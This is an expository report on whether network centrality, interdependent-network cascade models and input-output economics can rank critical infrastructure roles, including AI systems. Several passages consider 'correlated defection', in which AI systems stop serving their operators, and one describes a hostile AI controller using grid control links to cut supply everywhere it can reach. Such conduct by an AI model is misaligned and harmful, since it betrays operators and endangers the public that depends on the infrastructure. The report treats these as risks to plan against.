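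Removing the ten nodes with the most power flowing through them blacked out 72% of the load on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten with the least flow. Removing nodes by degree or betweenness also did notably more damage than removing random nodes. Which strategy did the most damage depended on the damage measure. It was betweenness when measured by distance, degree when measured by connectivity loss, and power flow when measured by blackout size.

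Connectivity loss also matched blackout size poorly in individual simulations. The correlation was 0.48 over all the simulations, and only 0.14 when the nodes failed in order of betweenness. Many failures that reduced connectivity by less than 10% caused very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues concluded that purely topological measures, which use only the pattern of links, can show general trends but can mislead when used alone. They still thought that defending substations with high traffic, degree or betweenness was likely to be cost-effective.

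Verma, Ellens and Kooij (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Context-Independent Centrality Measures Underestimate the Vulnerability of Power Grids*. They used the European high-voltage grid, with 1,254 nodes, and gave every node a capacity of 1.5 times its normal load. In each run they removed a node from the top of a ranking by degree, betweenness, closeness or node significance, which measures how much power passes through a node to its neighbours. They then let the flows redistribute and switched off any node that exceeded its capacity. For comparison, they averaged the damage from 100 random removals.

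The node with the highest significance caused about 20 times as much damage as the top node by any of the three ordinary measures. The top nodes by those ordinary measures caused less damage than a random node did on average. Verma and colleagues concluded that a centrality measure for power grids has to take power into account.

There are reasons to discount the factor of 20. The comparison rests on four nodes in one grid, one from each ranking. Kooij also helped design node significance, and the measure has an advantage because it uses the same kind of flow calculation that determined the damage. The simulation was also erratic, in that slightly more spare capacity sometimes made the final damage worse, because a different set of nodes dropped out in the first step and the grid broke up differently. Hines and colleagues also found power flow the better guide, though they found that removing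 several nodes by degree or betweenness did clearly more damage than removing nodes at random.

Both studies calculated the flows with the DC approximation, which ignores voltage problems. This seems to make their blackouts too small. *Towards Statistical Methods for Minimizing Effects of Failure Cascades* (2022) reports more line failures and more lost load with the full AC equations, and *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022) finds that DC calculations miss a type of collapse that a dynamic model reveals. The approximation may still rank the blackouts correctly, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the order.

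In *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models*, LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues (2013) tested whether an analyst can estimate the damage from a given failure without calculating the flows. Their measures therefore describe the whole damaged network and do not score single nodes. On a small test system with 24 nodes and 38 lines, they removed all the nodes one by one in 1,000 random orders, then did the same for the lines. They compared nine estimates that need less computation with the load that the full AC model could no longer supply.

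The estimates improved as they used more information about the system. The worst used only the graph's structure, such as the longest of the shortest routes between nodes. Distinguishing generators from consumers helped somewhat. The best simple estimates also used quantities such as demand and generator capacity. One, power connection loss, adds up the demand at every node that no longer has a route to any power source. Another, power not supplied, divides each generator's capacity among the nodes it can reach until the capacity runs out. Neither includes the physics of current, but both came much closer to the AC result than the purely topological measures did.

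LaRocca and colleagues noticed that a measure could be about right on average but badly wrong for a particular failure. They called topology-based measures "of limited value" for studying a particular power system under specific failures. The estimates in the middle of the range performed well, which is more useful for AI roles because it suggests that adding one number to each node can improve a ranking a lot without a full simulation. The study covered only random failures on one small invented system and left out cascades, so it is uncertain how large the improvement would be elsewhere.

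### Later tests and other networks

A recent test on single transmission lines supports this finding. In *Centrality-based Structural-Electrical Contingency Screening and Transmission Reinforcement Prioritization*, Tiwari, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) removed each line in turn from a standard network of 39 nodes and 46 lines. They ranked the lines by how much each removal changed the nodes' centralities, and separately by how heavily it loaded the remaining lines. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.32 for betweenness and 0.20 for closeness, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A ranking based on power flows had a correlation of 0.81 with the loading ranking.

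The correlation for current-flow betweenness, a variant that lets current spread over all paths as electricity does, was only 0.22. This is probably because it still sends one unit between every pair of nodes, while real power flows in differing amounts from particular generators to particular towns.

Tiwari and colleagues left out 11 of the 46 lines because removing any one of them splits the network in two. Those are the cases most like node B, where position ought to matter most, so the low correlations apply only to removals that leave the grid in one piece. Tiwari and colleagues recommend the centralities as a quick first filter before detailed study, but a filter whose correlation with real severity is 0.2 or 0.3 would probably discard many of the dangerous cases. It would also save little time, since their whole analysis, including the flow calculations, took under a minute on an ordinary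 workstation.

Results for roads are similar. *Where to look for power Laws in urban road networks?* ranked junctions by several centralities, removed them in order and measured how large a connected piece of the network remained. Betweenness began to pick out the most critical junctions only after 10% of junctions had been removed in Birmingham, and 25% in Chicago and Isfahan. It had no particular advantage in the other cities. It should have had a good chance of doing well, because the test measured damage as Albert and colleagues do, without traffic. Its weak performance may be partly because the scores were calculated on the intact network and not updated as junctions were removed.

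In the simulations of *Congestion and centrality in traffic flow on complex networks*, central nodes carried about as much traffic as their betweenness scores implied when traffic was light. Betweenness becomes a worse predictor as traffic grows, because it assumes that traffic takes the shortest routes. Central nodes become congested, and the network runs better if some traffic takes longer routes.

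Ranking gave a more encouraging result in software, which also resembles a network of AI systems more closely than a power grid does. Henry and colleagues studied Train Ticket, an application made of many small services that call each other. When one service fails, errors also appear in the services that depend on it. To find the source, the researchers started a PageRank walk from the services showing errors and ran it backwards along the calls. The top-ranked service was the faulty one in 89% of cases.

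Reversing the direction of the walk made a decisive difference, because the causes lay upstream of the symptoms. In a separate artificial benchmark, methods that relied only on degree performed much worse when the network contained decoy hubs, which had many links but had caused nothing. The software result concerns finding a fault that has already happened, which is easier than predicting which fault would be worst. Still, it suggests that position can be informative if the links are real dependencies and the walk follows them in the right direction.

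### What travels between AI roles

The problems in these tests come mostly from the assumptions built into the scores. Verma and colleagues cite Stephen Borgatti's 2005 warning that every centrality measure assumes a particular kind of flow and can give misleading results on a network where things flow differently. Engineers at least know the right assumption for a power grid, because they have equations for current. The links between AI roles carry instructions, data and permissions, which behave differently from electricity and from one another.

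Data can be copied, so a forecasting system can send the same complete forecast to ten others. PageRank divides a node's score among its outgoing links, so it understates what a corrupted forecast could do. A count of everything downstream that relies on the forecast would fit better. Data also often arrives by more than one route, and a system that compares two sources may detect that one is wrong.

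Instructions run in one direction and have force only where the receiver has to obey. If a person approves every order from one AI system before another acts on it, the link is much weaker than it looks on a map. Permissions are even more unusual because no quantity moves from node to node. One system gives another the right to open a file, spend money or control a machine, and a system allowed to grant rights can add links after the map is drawn. A ranking may therefore be out of date within two months.

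Suppose the first group of five in the invented network is AI systems at the power company, and the second is the town water company's billing assistant, pump scheduler, crew dispatcher and two clerical systems. B passes messages between the companies through the crew dispatcher. The billing assistant and the pump scheduler have identical scores on every measure in the table, because each has four links and neither lies on a shortest path between two other systems. Yet an earlier estimate put the daily loss at 1 if billing stopped and 20 if the pumps stopped. Likewise, B's betweenness score is 25 whether it forwards a weekly newsletter or orders to shut down pumps.

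Adding a quantity to each node, which worked for LaRocca and colleagues, would distinguish these cases. For each role, a defender could add up the daily losses of all the functions that the role can command, directly or through other systems. If the water company's systems act on whatever B forwards, B's total is 31, made up of 20 for the pumps, 8 for the crews, 1 for billing and 1 for each of the two clerical systems. If B forwards only newsletters, its total is 0. In both cases, the pump scheduler's total is 20 and the billing assistant's is 1.

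The total is rough because losses in different functions may overlap or make each other worse, and estimating leverage from it also requires the AI share and the substitution time. Finding out which orders a system will obey takes work too, whereas anyone with the message logs can compute betweenness in seconds. That difference in effort is probably the main reason to expect people to use the wrong measure.

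Like the crude leverage estimate, centrality measures each role as if all the others were working. If a second connector, B2, links a different node in each group, B's betweenness falls to 12.5, and losing B alone no longer cuts anyone off because messages can go through B2. Losing both connectors still cuts off all 25 pairs. If both are AI systems built on the same model, they may fail together.

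Tiwari and colleagues measured the same effect in their 39-node grid by comparing the joint damage from removing two lines with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. The two were about equal for most pairs, but in 115 of 547 pairs the joint damage was more than 5% greater than the sum, and in the worst pair it was over seven times the sum. A list of the most dangerous single lines would have missed some of these pairs. Failures that pass back and forth between interdependent networks make ranking even harder.

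There are no equations for AI roles like those for electric current, so nobody can yet run the kind of test that showed the weakness of centrality in power grids. A company could instead switch off one role at a time, and then a few pairs, during a planned exercise and record which functions stop and for how long. The records would show whether betweenness, the command total or some simpler count best predicts the disruption, but not which roles an AI system could use for steering.

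## Simulations of cascades between coupled networks

A power cut can stop the AI system that runs the grid, and that failure can cause a second power cut. Centrality scores can't represent this kind of cascade. Since 2009, physicists and engineers have simulated such cascades with pairs of networks whose nodes depend on each other. The first results suggested that these pairs are very fragile. Later results suggested that connecting two networks can also make them safer, depending on what the connections do and whether a node can keep working without its partner.

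### Failures that pass back and forth

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents the simplest model of these cascades. Networks A and B have the same number of nodes, and each node in A is paired with one in B. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected piece of its own network. A shock removes some of A's nodes at random, and their partners in B fail with them. Any node that this cuts off from the largest piece of its network then fails too, and so does its partner, which may break up the other network further. The cascade stops when the surviving nodes form a single connected piece in both networks.

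Suppose a region has six substations, each with its own AI controller. Power lines join the substations in the chain 6–1–2–3–5–4, while the controllers exchange data along a different chain, 3–1–2–4–6–5. Substation 6 then burns out.

| Step | What fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Substation 6 | The fire |
| 2 | Controller 6 | It has no power |
| 3 | Controller 5 | Its only data link ran through controller 6 |
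| 4 | Substation 5 | It has no controller |
| 5 | Substation 4 | Its only power line ran through substation 5 |
| 6 | Controller 4 | It has no power |

One fire shuts down half the region. If the substations had not needed controllers, the region would have lost only substation 6. The damage spreads because the two chains run in different orders, so losing a node at the edge of one network can disconnect nodes elsewhere in the other. If the controllers' chain had followed the same order as the power lines, the fire would have shut down only one substation and one controller.

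### An abrupt threshold

Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model for large networks with randomly placed links, averaging *k* links per node. Let *p* be the fraction of nodes that survive the first shock and *P* the fraction still working at the end. In a random network, the chance that a node has no link to the working part is e^(−*kP*). For a single network, this gives

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*)).

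In a coupled pair, a node and its partner must both have a link to the working part of their own network, so the bracket appears twice:

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

When *P* is small, the bracket is roughly *kP*. A single network can therefore keep a small working part as long as *pk* is greater than 1, and it collapses when fewer than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the shock. In a coupled pair, the bracket is squared, which makes it much smaller, so a small working part can't sustain itself and the pair keeps either a large working part or none. The pair's threshold is about 2.4554/*k*, at which point 1.2564/*k* of the nodes still work. The abstract gives the constant as 2.445, apparently a misprint, since the paper's equations give 2.4554.

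With *k* = 4, the threshold is 0.25 for a single network and about 0.61 for a coupled pair. The table gives the share of nodes still working at the end, calculated from the two formulas.

| Nodes surviving the shock | Working, single network | Working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |

Coupling does little harm after a small shock. But when the share of nodes that survive the initial shock drops from 62% to 60%, the share of both networks' nodes still working after the cascade drops from more than a third to zero.

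The collapse at 60% is also slow. The working share falls to 53% when network A breaks up and to 43% when B does, then to 39%, 36% and 34% over the next three steps. For several steps after that it falls by less than two percentage points a step. The decline then speeds up, and nothing sizeable is left after about fifteen steps. An operator watching the middle of the collapse could easily conclude the damage was levelling off.

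Coupling also changes how hubs affect a network's resilience. Albert and colleagues had found that a network with a few highly connected hubs survives random failures well. Buldyrev and colleagues found that in coupled pairs with the same average number of links, the more unevenly the links are spread, the more easily the pair collapses. A hub in one network may depend on a node with only one or two links in the other, and the hub fails when that node is cut off. A score based on a node's position in its own network does not reflect this weakness.

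*Recent Progress on Hybrid Percolation Transitions* reports that researchers have observed such effects in coupled magnetic and superconducting networks, so the mathematics describes at least some physical systems. Infrastructure is a harder case because the model's rules are strict. For example, a town that loses its connection to the national grid has no power in the model, even if it has its own power station.

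### When only some nodes need a partner

Most real networks depend on each other only partly. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models this with two networks, A and B, in which a fraction *q*_A of the nodes in A depend on a partner in B and a fraction *q*_B of the nodes in B depend on a partner in A. The remaining nodes can work without a partner.

This model fits AI fairly well. Let A be a power grid and B the AI systems that help run it. Every AI system needs electricity, so *q*_B = 1. *q*_A is the fraction of substations that stop when their AI system stops because nobody can take over. If both networks have the same average number of links per node, the AI network collapses suddenly when *q*_A is above about 0.208, dropping from a substantial size to nothing as the initial damage grows. Below that value, the AI network shrinks smoothly to nothing, while the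 grid keeps a working core. Failures still pass back and forth between the networks, so weak coupling makes the collapse more gradual but doesn't prevent the cascade.

At the dividing value, with *k* = 4, the AI network disappears when about 46% of the grid's nodes survive the shock, compared with 61% when every node in both networks needs its partner. About a fifth of the grid still works at that point. In this model, training enough operators to run four in five substations by hand would make the collapse gradual instead of sudden.

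The value 0.208 is not a safe limit, because it comes from networks whose links ignore distance. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) instead models two square grids in which each node connects only to its neighbours. Any coupling above zero between these grids makes the collapse abrupt. With full coupling, they collapse when fewer than 82.6% of the nodes survive, compared with 59.3% for a single square grid. Power lines and pipes follow geography, so real networks may be closer to these grids than to random networks.

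The distance between interdependent nodes also affects how a cascade spreads. In *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026), damage starts locally and grows outwards when each node depends on a nearby one, while long-range dependencies produce abrupt cascades across the whole system. Many AI dependencies are long-range. For example, a pumping station may rely on an AI model that runs in a data centre hundreds of miles away and also serves stations in other regions.

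### When links carry load

Some of the disagreement over whether coupling adds risk arises because "coupling" has two meanings. *Physical Realizations of Interdependent Networks* describes dependency links, which make a node fail when its partner fails, and connectivity links, which join nodes into a working network. Buldyrev and colleagues coupled their networks with dependency links only. A power line between two regional grids instead lets one grid send its excess load to the other.

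Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied the second kind of coupling with a sandpile model. Grains of sand, which represent load, fall on nodes at random. When a node has as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain to each neighbour, and those neighbours may topple in turn. They simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes, in which each node had three links inside its own network and, with a chosen probability, one link to the other. They dropped two million grains and counted the cascades that toppled more than half of one network.

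Raising the probability of an outside link from 0.001 to about 0.075 reduced the chance of such a large cascade by 70%. The other network mostly absorbed the extra load. Beyond 0.075, the chance rose again because load could return more easily and each new link added capacity, which let more load build up. When Brummitt and colleagues raised the number of lines between two real grids in the southeastern United States from 0 to 8 and then 16, large cascades became less common in one of the grids.

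However, small cascades became more common with every added link, and the largest cascades across both networks together grew slightly. The best probability may also differ between the two networks. When one had three links per node and the other four, the smaller-capacity network did best at a probability of about 0.05 and the larger-capacity one at about 0.3. The sandpile model doesn't follow the laws of electric circuits, so the exact optimum has little meaning for a real grid.

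For AI systems, the equivalent of a load-carrying link is an arrangement to send work elsewhere when one system is overloaded. For example, a hospital might pass requests to a second supplier when its scheduling system is overloaded. That would help with overload, but much less with a correlated defection if both suppliers used the same model.

### A power grid with a control centre

Engineers had a more basic objection, that the coupled models include the ways a connection can spread harm but leave out the reason for building it. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, tested this on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. They made a communication network by copying the grid and rewiring 10% of the copy's links, then connected a fraction *q* of the grid's nodes to it.

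In the model of Korkali and colleagues, a control centre uses the communication network to help relieve overloaded power lines. Once every simulated minute, it collects readings from all the nodes it can reach and calculates the smallest cuts in supply and demand needed. The simulation recalculates the power flows after each failure and stops after at most 30 simulated minutes. Korkali and colleagues removed a random 5% of the nodes and recorded how often at least half of the original demand still had power. They tested three versions of the coupling, with 1,000 random trials for each setting, and compared these versions with the model of Buldyrev and colleagues.

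| Version | If a grid node loses power | If a communication node fails | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Its communication node keeps working on batteries | The grid node loses only remote control | Safer |
| Intermediate | Its communication node may fail, and is likelier to if more of the load is lost | The grid node loses only remote control | Safer |
| Vulnerable | Its communication node fails | The grid node fails at once | Riskier |
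| Buldyrev and colleagues | Its communication node fails | The grid node fails at once | Riskier |

The grid was most robust with every node connected in the ideal and intermediate versions, and with no connections in the other two. The intermediate and vulnerable versions differ mainly in whether a grid node can keep running when it loses its controller. Korkali and colleagues consider the vulnerable version unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid such failures. An earlier version of the paper, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), adds that connections did only slight harm in the vulnerable case when measured by the average load still connected.

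In a separate experiment, Korkali and colleagues compared five kinds of network, first with failures that spread to neighbours like an infection and then with power flows. Both methods ranked the networks in nearly the same order, with the most uniform, a square lattice, as the most vulnerable and the one with hubs as the most robust. The simpler infection method was therefore useful for ranking networks, but it gave wrong results for the effect of coupling.

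The two camps also interpret the same events differently. *Robustness of One-to-Many Interdependent Higher-order Networks Against Cascading Failures* (2025) describes the Italian blackout of September 2003 as a failure that passed from the power grid to communications and back until everything collapsed. Korkali and colleagues say that communication failures slowed the repairs, which prolonged the blackout but did not spread it further. *6G Resilience* (2025), a white paper on future mobile networks, still repeats the more pessimistic view, citing Buldyrev and colleagues for the claim that resilient systems may be less resilient once they depend on each other.

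Korkali and colleagues found that full coupling is safest, but their simulations assume that the control centre always chooses the best action available to it. Correlated defection by AI systems would break that assumption. If an AI system ran the control centre and stopped serving its operator, it could use the links that made the grid safer to cut off supply at every node it could reach. The simulations did not include a hostile controller, so the finding applies only while the controller is trustworthy.

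### Rankings from recent simulations

Two papers from 2026 use a simulator called the Modified Implicative Interdependency Model (MIIM). Its rules specify which power and communication components depend on which others, and a component can run at reduced capacity as well as fail. Both papers use a standard test grid with 118 main nodes, joined to a communication network.

In *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026), four simulated storms directly knocked out between 68 and 158 components. The cascades that followed affected only 18 to 25 more, and each ended within three steps. These cascades were far more limited than the runaway collapse in Buldyrev and colleagues' model. The paper attributes the limited spread to the test system's layout, dependencies and redundancy, and warns against assuming that other systems would behave the same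 way.

The other paper, *A Machine-Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power-Communication Networks* (Roy and Hylviu, 2026), tries to rank single components. Roy and Hylviu simulated 10,446 combinations of one to four failures among 446 components. They scored each combination by the average loss of operation over ten steps, then gave each component the average score of the combinations that included it.

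The ranking changed somewhat when Roy and Hylviu repeated the exercise with other random samples, with an average correlation of 0.854 between rankings. Betweenness had a correlation of 0.689 with the simulated ranking and degree 0.648, both much higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 that Tiwari and colleagues found for single power lines. This is probably partly because MIIM spreads failures along fixed dependencies, which resemble a graph more closely than electric current does.

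The measures did worse at the top of the list, which matters most to a defender who can rehearse manual operation for only a few systems. Only three of the ten components that betweenness ranked highest were in the simulator's top ten. Adding a bonus for gateways, the devices that join parts of the communication network, lowered the overall correlation to 0.599 but raised the top-ten overlap to five.

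Roy and Hylviu also trained a machine-learning model to imitate the simulator. It ran about 158 times faster and reached a correlation of 0.838, but it too found only three of the top ten. It ranked the simulator's fourth-place sensor 247th because that sensor had no links in the graph used for training. An AI system that only monitors readings could be ranked far too low in the same way if the analyst's map records orders but not who relies on the readings.

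Roy and Hylviu acknowledge that a high average score doesn't show that protecting a component would help, since the component may have failed alongside more damaging ones. They recommend simulating each proposed protection before paying for it.

### Ranking fallbacks instead of nodes

Most of the models in this dispute were not built to rank nodes. Buldyrev and colleagues and Parshani and colleagues remove nodes at random and calculate what happens to the whole pair of networks. A town can't use their thresholds to decide whether its pump scheduler matters more than its billing assistant. The models do suggest asking, for each role, whether the function stops when the AI system stops and how many other functions depend on AI in the same way.

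The answer to the first question depends on time, which the simplest models leave out because their steps have no duration. Korkali and colleagues' cascades were over within 30 simulated minutes. If operators need half a day to take over the pumps, a cascade that fast would end before they could do so, and the pumps would count as fully dependent. Half a day would be quick enough if the only danger were the water tanks slowly running dry.

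A simulation can then rank the possible fallbacks by adding them one at a time and measuring how much damage each prevents. In the example with six substations, suppose one substation could run without its controller. When the fire starts at substation 6, a fallback at substation 5 saves both 5 and 4. A fallback at substation 4 saves nothing, because 4 still loses its power line when 5 fails. If the fire starts at substation 3 instead, substations 5 and 4 are cut off from the larger part of the grid whatever their controllers do. In that case the fallback is useful at substation 6, whose controller loses its data link.

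A ranking therefore needs many starting failures. In a single company with forty AI systems, 9,880 groups of three could fail, and a laptop would simulate all of them in under four minutes at the speed Roy and Hylviu report. Writing accurate rules about which systems depend on which others would take far longer.

If correlated defection stops every controller at once, failures can no longer pass back and forth between the networks, and the outcome depends on which substations can run without a controller. In Parshani and colleagues' model with *k* = 4, the grid keeps a connected core as long as more than a quarter of its substations have a working fallback. This threshold is optimistic for a real grid because the model ignores overloaded lines.

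The location of the fallbacks also matters. With all six controllers down, fallbacks at substations 1, 2 and 3 would leave three substations joined by power lines, while fallbacks at 6, 2 and 5 would leave three isolated ones that can't support each other. The value of a fallback depends on which other functions have one, so scoring each AI role separately may lead a defender to choose a poor set.

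## Rankings by economic dependence

A power cut costs an economy more than the price of the undelivered electricity, because shops, factories and banks lose business too. Economists estimate these knock-on losses with input-output models, which track purchases between sectors. Governments already publish the data for whole countries, and the models express each sector's loss in money, which makes sectors easy to rank. However, the purchase data reflect a service's price, which can be far less than the damage its absence would do.

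### Input-output tables

Wassily Leontief won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for the input-output model. The model starts from a table with one row and one column for each sector. A sector's row lists its sales to each sector and its final demand, which is sales to households and other final users. Its column lists its purchases from each sector and its value added, which is mostly wages and profits.

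Suppose a country's communications sector sells services worth £100 million a year and buys £10 million of electricity. Its input coefficient for electricity is 10/100 = 0.1, so each pound of phone and internet service takes ten pence of electricity. Leontief's model collects these coefficients in a matrix *A* and states that

*x* = *Ax* + *F*,

where *x* is the list of sector outputs and *F* is final demand. In words, each sector produces enough to cover what the sectors use up and what final users buy. The solution is *x* = (*I* − *A*)^(−1) *F*, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse adds up every round of supply, including the electricity behind a phone call, the fuel behind that electricity and the phone calls that the fuel company makes.

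The coefficients are fixed, so doubling the number of phone calls exactly doubles the electricity they need, and companies don't replace one input with another when prices change.

### The inoperability model

Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted Leontief's model to infrastructure failures. The adapted model tracks inoperability, the fraction of a sector's normal output that is lost, from 0 to 1. In its usual form, the equation is

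*q* = *A∗q* + *c∗*.

Here *q* lists each sector's total inoperability and *c∗* lists the direct losses, both as fractions of normal output. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the interdependency matrix *A∗* is the inoperability that sector *i* would suffer if sector *j* lost all its output. The solution is *q* = (*I* − *A∗*)^(−1) *c∗*.

An invented economy with electricity (E), communications (C) and finance (F) shows how the equation ranks sectors:

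*q*_E = 0.1 *q*_C + *c*_E

*q*_C = 0.5 *q*_E + *c*_C

*q*_F = 0.3 *q*_E + 0.6 *q*_C + *c*_F

Suppose electricity directly loses 0.2 of its output. Communications then loses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and finance loses 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.12. Because of the loss in communications, electricity loses another 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which starts a new and smaller round. The table gives the results after all the rounds, for a direct loss of 0.2 in each sector in turn.

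| Sector hit | Electricity loses | Communications loses | Finance loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.211 | 0.105 | 0.126 | 0.44 |
| Communications | 0.021 | 0.211 | 0.133 | 0.36 |
| Finance | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

Electricity ranks first by row total, because the same direct loss does the most total damage when it starts there. The columns give a different ranking, with finance losing about 0.26 through failures in the other two sectors and electricity only 0.02. The row totals match the question behind the lifeline lists, while the columns are closer to the question the Delphi panel answered. This helps explain why the experts ranked finance high and the lifeline lists omit it.

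In these totals, losing a tenth of finance counts the same as losing a tenth of electricity. Analysts usually multiply each sector's inoperability by its normal output to get a loss in money. If finance is five times the size of each of the other two sectors, the totals become 0.95 for electricity, 0.89 for communications and 1.00 for finance. Finance moves from last place to first, although the dependencies are unchanged.

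### Where the coefficients come from

Analysts usually calculate the entries of *A∗* from purchases, multiplying the input coefficient by the buying sector's output and dividing by the selling sector's output. If the electricity sector in the earlier example has an output of £200 million, the entry for electricity's dependence on communications is 0.1 × 100/200 = 0.05. This is the share of electricity that communications buys, and it implies that the power companies would lose 5% of their sales if the phone companies closed.

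That is the wrong direction for a power cut. The phone companies spend only 10% of their revenue on electricity but could lose nearly all their output without it, and no entry in the table records this. Sprintson and Oughton (2026), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods*, note that the inoperability model captures only upstream effects, meaning effects on suppliers. If the 0.3 in the three-sector example came from purchases, power companies would be buying 30% of all financial services, which is absurd. The example makes sense only if the 0.3 is someone's judgment of how much of finance's work would stop without power.

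The equation therefore works both with coefficients based on good data that don't measure quite what the analyst needs and with more relevant ones estimated by judgement. The results are also averages over a whole country or region, and Haimes, Santos and colleagues (2008) warn in *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures* that this can hide risks concentrated in one place.

### Adding recovery

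The basic equation has no time in it. Lian and Haimes (2006), in *Managing the risk of terrorism to interdependent infrastructure systems*, used a dynamic version:

*q*(*t* + 1) = *q*(*t*) + *K*[*A∗q*(*t*) + *c∗*(*t*) − *q*(*t*)].

The bracket is the gap between a sector's current inoperability and the level the static equation gives for the current state of the other sectors. *K* is a diagonal matrix containing each sector's recovery rate. A sector with a rate of 0.5 per day closes half of its gap each day.

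Suppose electricity recovers at 0.5 per day, communications at 0.25 and finance at 0.1. Electricity's inoperability starts at 0.2 and, with no further direct damage, falls to 0.10 after one day and about 0.05 after two. Communications' inoperability starts at zero and peaks at about 0.03 on the second day, when electricity has mostly recovered.

The total loss over all days equals the static total divided by the recovery rate of the sector that was hit. The other sectors' rates affect when the losses occur but not their sum.

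| Sector hit | Static total | Recovery rate per day | Total over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Communications | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.46 |
| Finance | 0.20 | 0.1 | 2.00 |

The ranking reverses again, this time because finance takes longest to recover. Recovery rates, which national accounts don't include, matter as much here as the dependencies.

Stocks can also delay a loss. In *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, Barker and Santos separate a sector's failure to produce from its failure to deliver. A refinery that stops production can still supply customers from its tanks, so they may not be affected for days. Where a sector can't store its product, Barker and Santos count backups such as generators instead. Stored decisions are less useful than stored goods. A water company could probably reuse yesterday's pump schedule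 for a day, but yesterday's list of faults would be little help to today's repair crews.

### Hulten's theorem

Hulten's theorem, from 1978, gives a much quicker way to rank sectors that needs no matrix. It applies to an efficient economy, roughly one where prices reflect costs and nobody could gain from moving resources elsewhere. In such an economy, a small percentage change in a sector's productivity changes total output by that percentage multiplied by the ratio of the sector's sales to GDP. If electricity sales are worth 4% of GDP, a 1% fall in the sector's productivity lowers GDP by 0.04%.

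The theorem works because companies keep buying electricity until the last unit is worth what they pay for it. When supply falls slightly, they give up the least valuable uses, such as lighting an empty corridor, so the price is a fair measure of the loss. After a large fall, they also have to give up uses worth far more than the price, such as running the factory.

How fast the damage grows depends on how easily buyers can replace the input, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a fraction *s* of the normal electricity supply remains. In a simple economy that combines electricity with everything else, GDP falls to *s*^0.04 of its normal level if the elasticity is 1. If the elasticity is 0.2, which makes electricity hard to replace, GDP falls to (0.04 × *s*^(−4) + 0.96)^(−1/4) of its normal level.

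| Electricity lost | GDP lost, sales-share rule | GDP lost, elasticity 1 | GDP lost, elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 2.7% | 11% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 8.8% | 78% |

The elasticity makes no visible difference for a 1% loss, but if electricity is hard to replace, the sales-share rule underestimates the damage from a 90% loss by a factor of more than 20.

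The order of sectors can also change with the size of the loss. Suppose restaurant sales are worth 8% of GDP and restaurants have an elasticity of 1, because people can cook at home. A 1% loss of restaurants reduces GDP by twice as much as a 1% loss of electricity. But losing half the restaurants costs 5.4% of GDP, while losing half the electricity costs 11%. A ranking by sales is therefore suitable for planning around everyday faults, but it could be badly wrong if many AI systems failed together, because that would be a large shock.

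Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended Hulten's theorem to larger shocks. They found that the effect of these shocks depends on factors the original theorem can ignore, including elasticities, links between sectors and returns to scale. Accounting for these nonlinear effects almost tripled the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Oil was a critical input that was hard to replace, so its share of sales was a poor guide to the size of the impact.

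Baqaee and Farhi also find that in the United States between 1948 and 2014, sectors with slow productivity growth took a rising share of sales when others could not do without them. They estimate that nonlinearities of this kind took 20 percentage points off productivity growth. If AI makes an essential service very cheap, the service's share of sales should instead shrink, and a ranking by sales would move it down the list even as everyone came to rely on it more.

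### Hurricane Ian, estimated nine ways

Input-output methods give widely different results for real blackouts. Sprintson and Oughton compared them on three American cases: Hurricane Ian in 2022, the Texas blackouts of 2021 and Tropical Storm Isaias in 2020. They estimated the direct loss of electricity sales in three ways: from the number of households without power, from the electricity not delivered, and from satellite images of night-time lights. They then put each estimate into three models.

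The first was the inoperability model. The second combined Leontief's model, which follows losses back to suppliers, with the Ghosh model, which follows them forward to customers. The third, the critical-input model, assumes that a given percentage loss of electricity stops the same percentage of production everywhere. The table gives the three models' estimates of the indirect loss in the United States from Hurricane Ian.

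| Basis for the direct loss | Direct loss | Inoperability | Leontief and Ghosh | Critical input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households without power | $43 million | $29 million | $55 million | $2.9 billion |
| Electricity not delivered | $99 million | $67 million | $125 million | $6.6 billion |
| Satellite images | $161 million | $109 million | $203 million | $10.8 billion |

The highest estimate is about 370 times the lowest, mostly because of the choice of model. Switching from the inoperability model to the critical-input model changes the result about a hundredfold, while changing the data on the direct loss changes it less than fourfold.

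The invented communications sector helps explain the gap. If the electricity supply halved, the sector's output would initially fall by £5 million under the Ghosh model, the value of the missing electricity. Under the critical-input model, it would fall by half, or £50 million. Real companies fall between the two, depending on their generators and how long the outage lasts.

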